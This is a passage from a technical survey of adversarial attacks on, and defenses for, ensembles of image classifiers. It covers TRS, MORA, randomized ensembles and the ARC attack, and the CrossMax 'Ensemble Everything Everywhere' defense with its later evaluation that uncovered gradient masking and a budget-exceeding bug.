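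The lower bound is

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)] / (c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε)] · √(2 − 2S′).

The attack fails on F with probability at most α, η_F and η_G are the networks' error rates on unaltered images, and S′ is the smallest cosine similarity between their gradients. Each c term is the change in loss from the original image to the altered one divided by the length of the gradient, with an adjustment for curvature. More similar gradients raise this bound too. Greater smoothness raises the lower bound and lowers the upper one, so gradient similarity predicts transfer better. Two smooth networks with similar gradients should still share many adversarial examples, so smoothness alone doesn't make transfer unlikely.

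The lower bound is weak, however. c_F is the largest value of its ratio over all images, with the curvature adjustment added, while c_G is the smallest, with the adjustment subtracted. For two identical networks, c_F is therefore at least as large as c_G, so the right-hand side is zero or negative whenever c_G + ε is positive, even though every adversarial example transfers between them. The bounds give a reason to try smoothing, but experiments are needed to tell whether it works.

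### The TRS objective and its results

For each pair of members, TRS adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

λ_a · |cos(∇J_F, ∇J_G)| + λ_b · max over x̂ near x of ( ‖∇J_F(x̂)‖ + ‖∇J_G(x̂)‖ )

The first term uses the absolute value of the cosine, so perpendicular gradients are best. Under GAL, the best gradients for two members are opposite, which *TRS* considers contradictory rather than diverse. For the second term, the trainer uses PGD to find the nearby point where the gradients are longest, then trains the networks to shorten them there. *LOTOS* (2024), which proposes making ensembles diverse layer by layer, describes TRS as a heuristic. TRS limits the length of the gradients, B, directly but their rate of change, β, only indirectly.

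The white-box results on CIFAR-10 separate the effects of the two terms. PGD ran for 50 steps.

| Ensemble | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, cosine term only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, gradients shortened only at the original image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

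With only the cosine term, the ensemble kept 56.1% accuracy against a single-step attack but 0% against PGD with half the perturbation budget. This gap is a common sign of gradient masking, and it suggests that making the gradients perpendicular at the original image hides adversarial examples from a single-step attack. Liu and colleagues had already found that ordinary ImageNet networks with almost perpendicular gradients share adversarial examples. Most of the gain in robustness came from shortening the gradients in the area around the image.

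TRS did better than DVERGE under PGD on CIFAR-10, and by a much larger margin on MNIST, where TRS kept 85.1% accuracy at ε = 0.15 and DVERGE kept 28.8%. But these comparisons leave out adversarial training. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three adversarially trained networks kept 69.1% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 59.2% at ε = 0.02, compared with 50.5% and 15.1% for TRS. The training setups differed, but those differences don't easily explain the 44-point gap at ε = 0.02.

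The black-box attacks used 18 adversarial versions of each image, made on ordinary ensembles. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.06, twice the usual budget, TRS kept more than 25% accuracy, while every other ensemble in the comparison kept less than 6%. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, TRS kept more than 85% and DVERGE 20.2%. DVERGE's accuracy halved when the attacker trained substitutes with DVERGE itself, but the main results in *TRS* do not include the equivalent test for TRS.

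### MORA: choosing which members to attack

Yu, Gao and Xu designed MORA in 2022 to attack ensembles whose members' gradients conflict. MORA changes the weight of each member's gradient during the attack.

An example with two classes shows why attacking all members equally wastes effort. Suppose three members assign the true class probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.01. The ensemble is right whether it averages these probabilities, which gives 0.53, or takes a majority vote. The attacker only has to push the second member below 0.50, because the first is hard to move and the third is already wrong.

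Let dᵢ be member i's logit for the wrong class minus its logit for the true class. An attack that combines the members follows

sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · ∇dᵢ ).

If the attacker simply adds up the members' cross-entropy losses, wᵢ is 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the member's probability for the true class. As with Strauss and colleagues' average gradient, the member that is already wrong gets the most weight. Better weights depend on how the ensemble combines its outputs, and the chain rule gives a natural choice for each method:

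- For averaged probabilities, wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest for members that are undecided.
- For averaged logits, all the weights are equal, because every member's logits always count the same.
- For a majority vote smoothed by dividing the logits by T, wᵢ = qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/T, where qᵢ is the resulting probability for the true class.

The next table shows how each choice divides the attacker's effort in the example, with T = 0.1.

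| Member's probability for the true class | Adding up losses | Averaged probabilities | Smoothed vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 4% | almost 0% |
| 0.60 | 29% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 71% | 4% | almost 0% |

If every member is very confident, all of these weights except the equal ones shrink towards zero, and the attacker has to rescale them to keep a usable gradient.

MORA worked against all three ways of combining outputs. It succeeded more often than recent white-box attacks on every ensemble tested, and it converged orders of magnitude faster. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the robust accuracy of most of the ensemble defenses to 0% or close to it with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, about two-thirds of the usual budget. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a budget of 0.01 was enough to do the same. PGD at ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10 had left TRS with 15.1% accuracy and eight-member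 DVERGE with 26.3%.

### Adding adversarial training

Yang and colleagues also trained DVERGE ensembles with an extra loss on adversarial examples made against each member. With eight members, the combination was 5.6 points more accurate than adversarial training alone on unaltered images. Under white-box attack, it was 1.4 points more accurate at ε = 0.01, but 3.0 points less accurate at 0.02 and 8.1 points less accurate at 0.03. Under black-box attack, the advantage also reversed, but at larger perturbations. The combination was 1.9 points more accurate at 0.03 and 6.0 points less accurate at 0.07.

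Yang and colleagues attribute this to the members' limited capacity, since a member that learns more non-robust features has less room for robust ones. The number of members also shifts the balance, because the DVERGE loss adds a term for every other member while the adversarial loss stays the same size. When DVERGE was combined with adversarial training, going from three to eight members raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.4% to 85.0%, but lowered white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 from 44.1% to 40.8%. Halving the weight of the DVERGE loss moved the balance back towards robustness. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training therefore trades robustness at large budgets for accuracy on unaltered images.

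Later designs still train on adversarial examples. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes one line of work that trains ensembles against various publicly available models. Another saves time by training on faster but weaker attacks while making the members' internal representations diverse. Training on weak attacks risks causing gradient masking, the problem that ensemble adversarial training was meant to fix.

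## Choosing a member at random, and the ARC attack

The ensembles described so far run every member on each image and combine the outputs. A randomized ensemble instead draws one member at random for each query and returns that member's label. An ensemble of five has to store five networks, but a query takes no more computation than with a single network. The attacker may know every weight and the probability of drawing each member, but has to choose a perturbation before the draw.

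Because the answer is random, evaluators report expected accuracy. If the ensemble draws member i with probability αᵢ, its expected accuracy on an altered image x′ with true label y is

L(x′, y) = Σᵢ αᵢ · 1[fᵢ(x′) = y],

where 1[…] is 1 if member i gives the right label and 0 otherwise. With three equally likely members, a perturbation that fools one of them leaves 67%, and one that fools two leaves 33%. A majority vote would score 100% and 0% in those cases. The measure also assumes that the attacker gets only one try. At an expected accuracy of 50%, an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has only about a 0.1% chance of failing every time.

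### The game-theoretic case

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses perturbations. A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of fixed choices that neither player can improve on alone.

They prove that no such pair exists for two classes if the attacker incurs even a small penalty λ for altering inputs. With this penalty, the attacker moves only the points that can cross the decision boundary. The defender can then relabel the region where those points land, which gives the attacker a reason to change the attack, and so on. So no deterministic classifier is the best response to every attack.

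Their second theorem is that mixing improves any deterministic classifier h₁. The defender finds the best attack on h₁, then the classifier h₂ that does best against that attack, and draws h₁ with a probability strictly between max(λ, 1 − λ) and 1. The attacker's best possible score (the error rate minus the penalty for attacking) is lower against this mixture than against h₁ alone. The theorem doesn't quantify the reduction, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't randomize. It also guarantees little when the penalty is small. If λ is 0.01, it covers only mixtures that use h₁ more than 99% of the time.

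Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both the attacker and the defender randomize in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. They start with an example on a line. Half the data lies at 0 with label −1, and a quarter lies at each of −1 and 1 with label +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. Classifier A outputs +1 only to the left of −½, and classifier B only to the right of ½.

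The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every point if the defender uses it alone. An even mixture of the two lowers the expected error from 100% to 75%. The attacker can still fool both classifiers on the outer points by moving them to 0, but moving a point that starts at 0 fools only A if it goes left and only B if it goes right. If the attacker always moves these middle points right, the defender can cut the error to 50% by switching to A, so the attacker should choose the direction by tossing a coin.

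The example shows that mixing A and B beats using either one alone, but not that it beats every deterministic classifier. A classifier that always answers −1 would be wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker did.

Meunier and colleagues' main theorem is more general. When both players may randomize, the lowest error that the defender can guarantee (or at least approach) equals the highest error that the attacker can force without knowing which classifier will answer. But a deterministic classifier may do equally well. If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, no altered image of one class can coincide with an altered image of another, so a deterministic classifier could in principle label them all correctly. Randomness can therefore help in theory, but the theorem does not establish that it will help image classifiers. In Meunier and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10,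 mixtures of adversarially trained networks beat a single one by a little more than one percentage point. Training two networks this way took about four times as long as training one.

### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues turned their second theorem into a defense called boosted adversarial training (BAT):

1. Train a first network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Use PGD to make adversarial versions of the training images against that network.
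3. Train a second network on those altered images, with their correct labels and no further attacks.
4. Draw the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

The second network stands in for the theorem's h₂. Attacks on the first network should fail against it because it has learned to classify the images they produce, but its training does not protect it against attacks on itself.

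Pinot and colleagues evaluated the mixture carefully, running PGD on the expected loss, which they computed exactly. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the mixture kept 55% accuracy after 100 steps, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 80% for the mixture and 83% for the single network.

The CIFAR-10 result was suspiciously good. An attacker could ignore the second network and reuse the attack that left a single adversarially trained network with 42% accuracy. If the mixture's first network was equally robust, and the second got every one of the resulting images right, expected accuracy would be

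0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%.

The attack designed for the mixture left accuracy at 55%, so it did less damage than an attack on one member would have. The same warning sign had appeared with Strauss and colleagues' ensembles.

### A maximum that fools neither member

Dbouk and Shanbhag traced the problem to the attack's objective. The attack, which they call adaptive PGD, follows the gradient of the expected loss, but the attacker wants to lower expected accuracy. In the earlier two-pixel example, the expected loss was highest at an image that every member still classified correctly. The same can happen under a Euclidean budget.

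In a simple example, an ensemble picks one of two linear classifiers, A and B, with equal probability. Each is right when its score is positive. Their weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. Both scores are 1 on the original image, so the image is at distance 1 from each decision boundary. The attacker may move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.1.

| Perturbation | Score of A | Score of B | Expected loss | Expected accuracy |
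|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.313 | 100% |
| 1.1 straight towards A's boundary | −0.10 | 1.55 | 0.468 | 50% |
| 1.1 midway between the two directions | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.493 | 100% |

Moving straight towards A's boundary fools A, and fooling both members would take a distance of 2, so the true robust accuracy is 50%. But moving towards A's boundary also raises B's score by 0.55, while the midway perturbation lowers both scores by 0.55 and so has a higher expected loss. The loss increases as the image approaches a boundary, while accuracy changes only when the image crosses it.

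Gradient ascent from the original image follows the middle line and stops at the midway point. The exact maximum is about 7° to either side, where the image has moved 0.66 towards one boundary and 0.43 towards the other. Like the midway point, it fools neither member.

Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if it finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists within the budget and every member classifies the original image correctly. Their proof that adaptive PGD is inconsistent uses two members with exactly opposite gradients. A random start would let the attack succeed in that case, but not in the 120° example.

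### How ARC works

Their own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), works on the members one at a time and checks expected accuracy directly. For linear classifiers with two classes, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation (δ = 0), and order the members from most to least likely to be drawn.
2. For the next member, compute the distance ζ to its decision boundary and the most efficient direction g for crossing it. For a Euclidean budget, g is the member's weight vector scaled to length 1, with the sign that lowers the score of the true class.
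3. Push the current perturbation in that direction and rescale the result to the full budget: δ′ = ε · (δ + βg) / ‖δ + βg‖.
4. Keep δ′ if expected accuracy is no higher than before, and otherwise return to δ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every member has had one turn.

The multiplier β determines how far the new direction overrides the old perturbation. If a member's boundary is within reach, ARC uses

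β = ε/(ε − ζ) · | y(w · δ)/‖w‖ + ζ | + ρ,

where w is the member's weight vector, y is 1 or −1, and ρ is a small positive number. This is large enough for δ′ to fool the member, whatever δ was. When the boundary is only just within reach, ε − ζ is small and β is large, because the perturbation then has to point almost straight at the boundary.

In the 120° example, ARC's first turn moves the image 1.1 towards A's boundary and reduces expected accuracy to 50%. In the second turn β is about 17, so the new perturbation points almost straight at B's boundary. It fools B, but A classifies the image correctly again. Expected accuracy is still 50%, so ARC accepts the change and ends with only B fooled. If the ensemble drew A 90% of the time, ARC would reject this change and keep A fooled.

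Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for randomized ensembles of binary linear classifiers. If some perturbation within the budget fools member m, m's boundary is closer than ε to the input. When ARC reaches m without having fooled any earlier member, the choice of β ensures that the next perturbation fools m, and ARC accepts it in step 4.

Under the guarantee, ARC finds an adversarial perturbation, but not necessarily the most damaging one. It could fool one of ten members when another perturbation would have fooled six. Guaranteeing the most damaging perturbation would be hard, because *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* shows that finding the optimal attack is NP-hard in general once the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, even if all of them are linear.

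The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. ARC treats each member as linear near the current image, uses its logits and their gradients to estimate which wrong class has the closest boundary, and takes a limited step. It repeats this procedure, 20 times in the CIFAR-10 tests. Checking every class is slow when there are many. On CIFAR-100, checking only the four most likely wrong classes cut the time for a full test from 50 minutes to less than four and changed the measured accuracy by 0.13 points.

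### What ARC did to BAT

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own BAT ensembles and chose the drawing probabilities that gave the highest accuracy under adaptive PGD. The first network's probability was about 90%. The table shows accuracy at ε = 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet). SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The networks were ResNet-18s for ImageNet and ResNet-20s for the other datasets.

| Dataset | First network alone, PGD | First network alone, ARC | BAT ensemble, adaptive PGD | BAT ensemble, ARC |
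|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10, BAT's 15-point advantage over the single network turned into a 5-point disadvantage when ARC attacked the ensemble. The 5-point figure still uses PGD for the single network, though. When both face ARC, the gap shrinks to 1.7 points, so BAT was roughly useless rather than clearly harmful. Varying the drawing probabilities confirmed this, since the best policy under ARC was to use the first network every time.

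The second network explains much of the drop. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 0%. Suppose an attacker runs ordinary PGD on each network separately and, for each image, keeps the more damaging result. On the 45.7% of images where the first network holds up, the attacker fools the second, which leaves 90% expected accuracy. On the others, the attacker fools the first, which leaves at most 10%. The total is

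0.457 × 90% + 0.543 × 10% ≈ 46.5%.

Two ordinary attacks would thus have removed about 15 of the 20 points that ARC removed.

The same calculation shows that ARC can miss adversarial examples. On SVHN, attacking each network separately with ARC would leave an expected accuracy of at most about 49%, but attacking the ensemble with ARC left 52.0%. ARC's results are therefore also upper bounds on robust accuracy.

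Strengthening PGD in the usual ways didn't expose the problem. On CIFAR-10, the BAT ensemble kept 61.1% accuracy under basic adaptive PGD, 62.8% when the attack started from a random point, and 63.0% with ten random restarts. With restarts, the attack keeps the result with the highest loss, but as in the 120° example, a perturbation that gives a higher expected loss can also give a higher expected accuracy.

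Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) broke BAT independently in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*.

### Drawing from DVERGE, ADP and TRS ensembles

An ensemble trained to average its members' outputs can instead answer with one member drawn at random. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested this with three DVERGE networks. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made on another member, but almost none of those made on itself. When each network was equally likely to be drawn and ε was 8/255, the ensemble kept 43.4% accuracy under adaptive PGD, about as much as an adversarially trained network, but 14.9% under ARC.

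An attack that fooled only one of the three members on each image would leave accuracy at 67%. ARC reduced it to 14.9%, so an average of about 2.6 of the three members must have misclassified each image.

Ensembles trained with ADP and TRS behaved similarly. ARC was stronger than adaptive PGD at every budget, by a wide margin for TRS. None of the individual members was robust, so choosing among them at random could add little robustness.

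Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested choosing at random among networks that were each adversarially trained with a different random seed. The two attacks gave nearly the same robustness estimates for these ensembles. Robustness rose slowly with the number of members, and using eight instead of one raised it by less than three points.

### When random choice helps

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) worked out exactly when drawing between two members beats using the better one. They use adversarial risk, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. Each image falls into one of five groups:

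- The attacker can fool either member, but not both with the same perturbation (share p₁).
- One perturbation fools both members (p₂).
- The attacker can fool only the first member (p₃).
- The attacker can fool only the second member (p₄).
- The attacker can fool neither.

If the ensemble draws the members with probabilities α₁ and α₂, its risk is

η = p₁ · max(α₁, α₂) + p₂ + p₃α₁ + p₄α₂.

Plotted against α₁, this is two straight lines that meet at ½. Its lowest value must therefore occur at 0, ½ or 1, so the defender should either toss a fair coin or always use the same member. The coin wins exactly when

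p₁ > |η₁ − η₂|,

where η₁ and η₂ are the members' own risks. The ensemble's risk is then ½(η₁ + η₂ − p₁). Two members with 45% robust accuracy each would reach 50% together if p₁ were 10%.

BAT does badly by this standard. Its second member can be fooled on every image, so η₂ is 100% and p₁ would have to exceed the first member's robust accuracy. For the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, p₁ would have to be more than 42.4% of all images, or about three quarters of those on which the first member is vulnerable. Such a large share is unlikely because adversarial examples transfer between networks. The result also shows that an unequal mixture, such as 80% and 20%, is never the only best choice.

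For M members ordered from lowest to highest risk, the ensemble's risk always satisfies

min over k of (ηₖ / k) ≤ η ≤ η_M.

The upper bound means that a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its worst member, but an ensemble that averages logits has no such guarantee. The lower bound is very optimistic. If four members each have 45% robust accuracy, it allows the ensemble to reach up to 86%.

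Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method called BARRE. It trains the first member with ordinary adversarial training. Each later member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole ensemble, including itself, so it never becomes as fragile as BAT's second network. During training, BARRE also lowers the probability of drawing members that the attack often fools. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under ARC at ε = 8/255.

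| Network | One adversarially trained network | Random draw, members trained independently | Random draw, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five members | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1, five members | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18, four members | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

These gains hold up against ARC, and answering a query takes the same computation as before. But most of the improvement comes from having several adversarially trained networks to choose from, and BARRE's special training adds at most 1.6 points. All the results are far from the theoretical limit, as Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge.

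*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends Meunier and colleagues' equilibrium result to a slightly different form of randomized adversarial training. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) replaces the infinite game with a finite one between known defenses and known attacks, and solves it by linear programming. The resulting mixture of defenses is optimal only against those attacks, so a new attack can defeat it.

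The defense may not need randomness at query time. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) makes several random choices in advance, fixes them, and takes a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. With enough choices, this deterministic classifier's loss under attack is closely tied to that of the randomized one. The number of choices needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. The vote always gives the same image the same label, but it has to run every classifier, which takes more computation than running one chosen at random.

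Mixing can also help in strategic classification, a related problem in which people change their own data, at a cost, to get a favorable label. In an example from *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), a mixture reduced the error rate from 43% to 34%. Many people could fool one of its two classifiers at an acceptable cost but not the other, so changing their data was no longer worthwhile. An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget incurs no cost for trying, so this deterrent doesn't carry over directly to adversarial examples.

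### Testing a randomized ensemble

Randomness also weakens AutoAttack, the standard test. AutoAttack combines gradient attacks with Square, a black-box attack that tries random changes to the input and keeps those that raise the loss. It includes Square partly to catch defenses that mask their gradients. But if the ensemble uses a different member for each query, the loss also varies with the member, so Square can keep changes that don't help the attack and reject ones that do.

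Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) demonstrated this in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate. The combined network had severely masked gradients, although every part of it was differentiable. Black-box attacks such as Square were partly effective against a single network of this kind, but failed against an ensemble that picked one of three at random. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble built on adversarially trained classifiers had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

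When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints a warning that recommends a special version for randomized models, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. The special version also contains only gradient attacks, which gradient masking can defeat. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models.

Researchers are still studying classifier randomization, for example in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* by Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026). Some of the evidence for it has the weakness that Boytsov and colleagues describe. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) compares two ways of using four encrypted classifiers. The ensemble without random selection resisted white-box attacks but not Square, while the one with random selection kept high accuracy under all of AutoAttack.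 An ensemble that masks its gradients and uses randomness to disrupt Square would produce the same results, so only an attack designed for this defense could show whether it is robust.

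## Ensemble Everything Everywhere, 2024, and the test that had its own error

Even a randomized ensemble needs several trained networks. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) instead builds an ensemble from the layers of a single network. The defense gives the network several noisy copies of the image at once, takes a prediction from each of many layers, and combines the predictions with a new rule called CrossMax.

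### One network as an ensemble

The noisy copies imitate the human eye, which never sees a still picture because it makes small, involuntary movements all the time. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels. For each resolution r of 32, 16, 8 and 4, the defense computes

xᵣ = enlarge( shrink(x, r) + noise ) + more noise

and also shifts the copy by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and color. It stacks the four copies into one input with 12 color channels instead of three. The noise has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, several times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031.

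The members of the ensemble are the layers of a ResNet152, a large image classifier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer to predict the image's class. When they attacked the network's final prediction on CIFAR-10, they fooled only the classifiers on the last few layers. If an attack made the network label a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still predicted "dog". Attacks on early, middle or late layers mostly failed to fool the classifiers on the other two groups.

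These experiments attacked one layer at a time, so they measured transfer between layers. As with the separate networks of 2017, they did not show whether a single perturbation could fool most of the layers together.

### CrossMax

Fort and Lakshminarayanan worried that an attacker could beat an average of logits by making one member extremely confident in the wrong class. CrossMax borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. It works in three steps:

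1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's highest logit, so its favorite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it, so every class has a top score of 0.
3. Give each class its k-th highest score across the layers, and choose the class with the highest result.

Suppose three layers classify an image into three classes, and an attacker has pushed layer A strongly towards the first class.

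| Layer | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 0) | (0, −10, −10) | (0, −10, −8) |
| B | (1, 3, 0) | (−2, 0, −3) | (−2, 0, −1) |
| C | (1, 2, 0) | (−1, 0, −2) | (−1, 0, 0) |

The average logits are (4, 1.67, 0), so averaging picks the first class, although two of the three layers give the second class their highest logit. With k = 2, CrossMax gives the classes scores of −1, 0 and −1 and picks the second. Raising layer A's 10 to 1,000 would increase the first class's lead in the average but would not change the CrossMax scores.

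The result depends on k. With k = 1, every class scores 0. With k = 3, the first class wins because two layers give it fairly good scores, while layer A gives the others very bad ones. The released code uses the third-highest score, but over many more layers.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tried CrossMax on ten separately trained networks, using the median as the final score. At ε = 4/255, the ensemble kept 22% accuracy with both subtractions, 4% with neither and 0% with both in reverse order. The networks were the same each time, so the gain could come from a better rule or from one that is harder to attack with gradients.

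### Why it was persuasive

The defense was accurate on unaltered images, needed no adversarial training and ran in a single pass through an ordinary network. Its measured robustness was also high. The table gives its accuracy at ε = 8/255 against the version of AutoAttack for randomized models.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With CrossMax over the layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
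| With CrossMax over three such networks | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Best earlier defense on RobustBench | 73.7% | 42.7% |

The CIFAR-10 figures for the new defense come from 128 images, so sampling error alone could account for its four-point lead. On CIFAR-100, the same results show accuracies of 40.6% and 37.3% under the two attacks in this version of AutoAttack, both below the earlier record. The 48.2% figure appears to come from running the attacked images through the network again, when fresh noise can restore the right answer. The extra adversarial training used FGSM, so it could itself have caused gradient masking.

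The network became robust only when Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained it at a low learning rate, and its robustness peaked early in training and then declined. This also looks suspicious in hindsight, because Boytsov and colleagues produced severe gradient masking in much the same way.

The most convincing evidence was visual. Attacks on an ordinary classifier usually produce what looks like noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain gray image and followed their network's gradient towards "apple", the result looked like an apple. An attack on a photograph of a pear added an edge down the middle and turned the pear into two apples. The researchers proposed that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust.

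Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, explain why this argument was reasonable. If an attack can draw an apple, the gradients must be somewhat useful, which seems to rule out masking. Adversarially trained networks also tend to have gradients that make sense to people. But earlier work had found that a network can have such gradients without being robust.

The pictures also came from much larger changes than the ones that matter for robustness. In the pear example, the attack could change each color value by up to 128/255, 16 times the usual limit. Gradients can be useful over that distance but useless close to the image.

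Another experiment by Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggests a different explanation for the recognizable pictures. They attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together and built the perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, with random shifts and noise at every step. The resulting pictures were again recognizable, although nobody had made these classifiers robust. The defense applies similar shifts, noise and changes of resolution to its input, so an attack on it may produce recognizable shapes whether or not the network is robust.

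### Two checks for a weak attack

Zhang and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, began by plotting the loss around an image. They chose one direction d₁ that led to an adversarial example and a random direction d₂ perpendicular to it, then measured the loss at

x + a · d₁ + b · d₂

for many values of a and b. On the full defense, the surface was covered in tall spikes, so a gradient at any one point gave little idea of where the loss would rise. With the random noise and shifts held fixed, the surface became much smoother but still had a large local minimum where an attack could get stuck. Averaging the loss over many random draws, as EOT does, revealed a usable overall slope with small spikes left on it.

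They then ran a test that Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini had proposed in 2022. It changes the network so that adversarial examples certainly exist, which means that any failure is the attack's fault:

1. Replace the network's last layer with a new one that has random weights and two output classes.
2. Train that layer so that every test image has a nearby image in the other class, but not one that random search would easily find.
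3. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Adversarial examples were known to exist in every test case, so an adequate attack should always succeed. The attack from the original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time. The test doesn't measure how robust the real defense is, but it shows that the original evaluation could not have measured its robustness reliably.

### Attacking a copy that uses the mean

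Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its official code and measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, nearly the same as its designers had. Their plain PGD attack with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54.0% and 34.6%. It probably did better than AutoAttack because its many steps helped average out the randomness.

The main obstacle was CrossMax. In the three-layer example, the first class's score depends only on the logits of layer C. Layers B and C both rank the second class first, which keeps its score at exactly 0. Small changes to the logits of layers A and B therefore affect neither score. As the attack proceeds, a different layer may supply the score, which can suddenly change the gradient's direction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this as an advantage because it gives the attacker a moving target.

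Zhang and colleagues made a copy of the defense that averages the layers' logits instead of combining them with CrossMax, so every layer always contributes to the gradient. The copy was much easier to attack. This could mean that CrossMax provides real robustness that the copy lacks, or that it only hides adversarial examples that both versions share.

They then tested the real defense on the adversarial examples they had made on the copy. If CrossMax provided the robustness, most of these examples should have failed. Instead, the examples reduced accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.6% to 22.2% on CIFAR-100. An attack that never used CrossMax lowered accuracy more than one aimed directly at it, which is a classic warning sign of gradient masking.

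Using EOT on the copy lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy further, to 27.5%. Additional refinements lowered it to 11.3%, and the best of two attacks left 10.9%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. On CIFAR-100, the final accuracy was 13.6%.

Each figure is based on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs because the defense is random. With 100 images, an accuracy near 11% has a margin of error of up to about six points either way, far less than the 51-point drop from the AutoAttack result.

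Schlarmann, Croce and Hein found a similar attack at about the same time and posted it as a public comment on the original paper, under the title "Robustness evaluation seems invalid". Croce and Hein had created AutoAttack, the test the defense had done so well on.

### An attack that exceeded its budget

The 10.9% and 13.6% figures come from a corrected paper. In the first version, released in November 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that the final attack left 3.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100.

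That attack took the adversarial examples made on the copy and improved them with a few more steps of PGD on the real defense. CrossMax still masked the gradients, but the images were now so close to fooling the network that PGD usually succeeded anyway. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19.8%. The attack then repeated this stage on the remaining images, for up to 20 rounds in all, and accuracy fell to 3.5%.

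Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the problem to these repeated rounds. Each round of PGD kept every pixel within 8/255 of its starting image, but each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. A pixel with a value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale could therefore rise to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. A correct attack would compare every round with the original image and never raise that pixel above 108.

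After n rounds, the total change could therefore be as large as

n · 8/255.

When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds allowed up to 160/255, enough to turn any image plain gray, so low accuracy at that point doesn't measure the defense's robustness. One altered image Fort published had an easily visible change of about 83/255.

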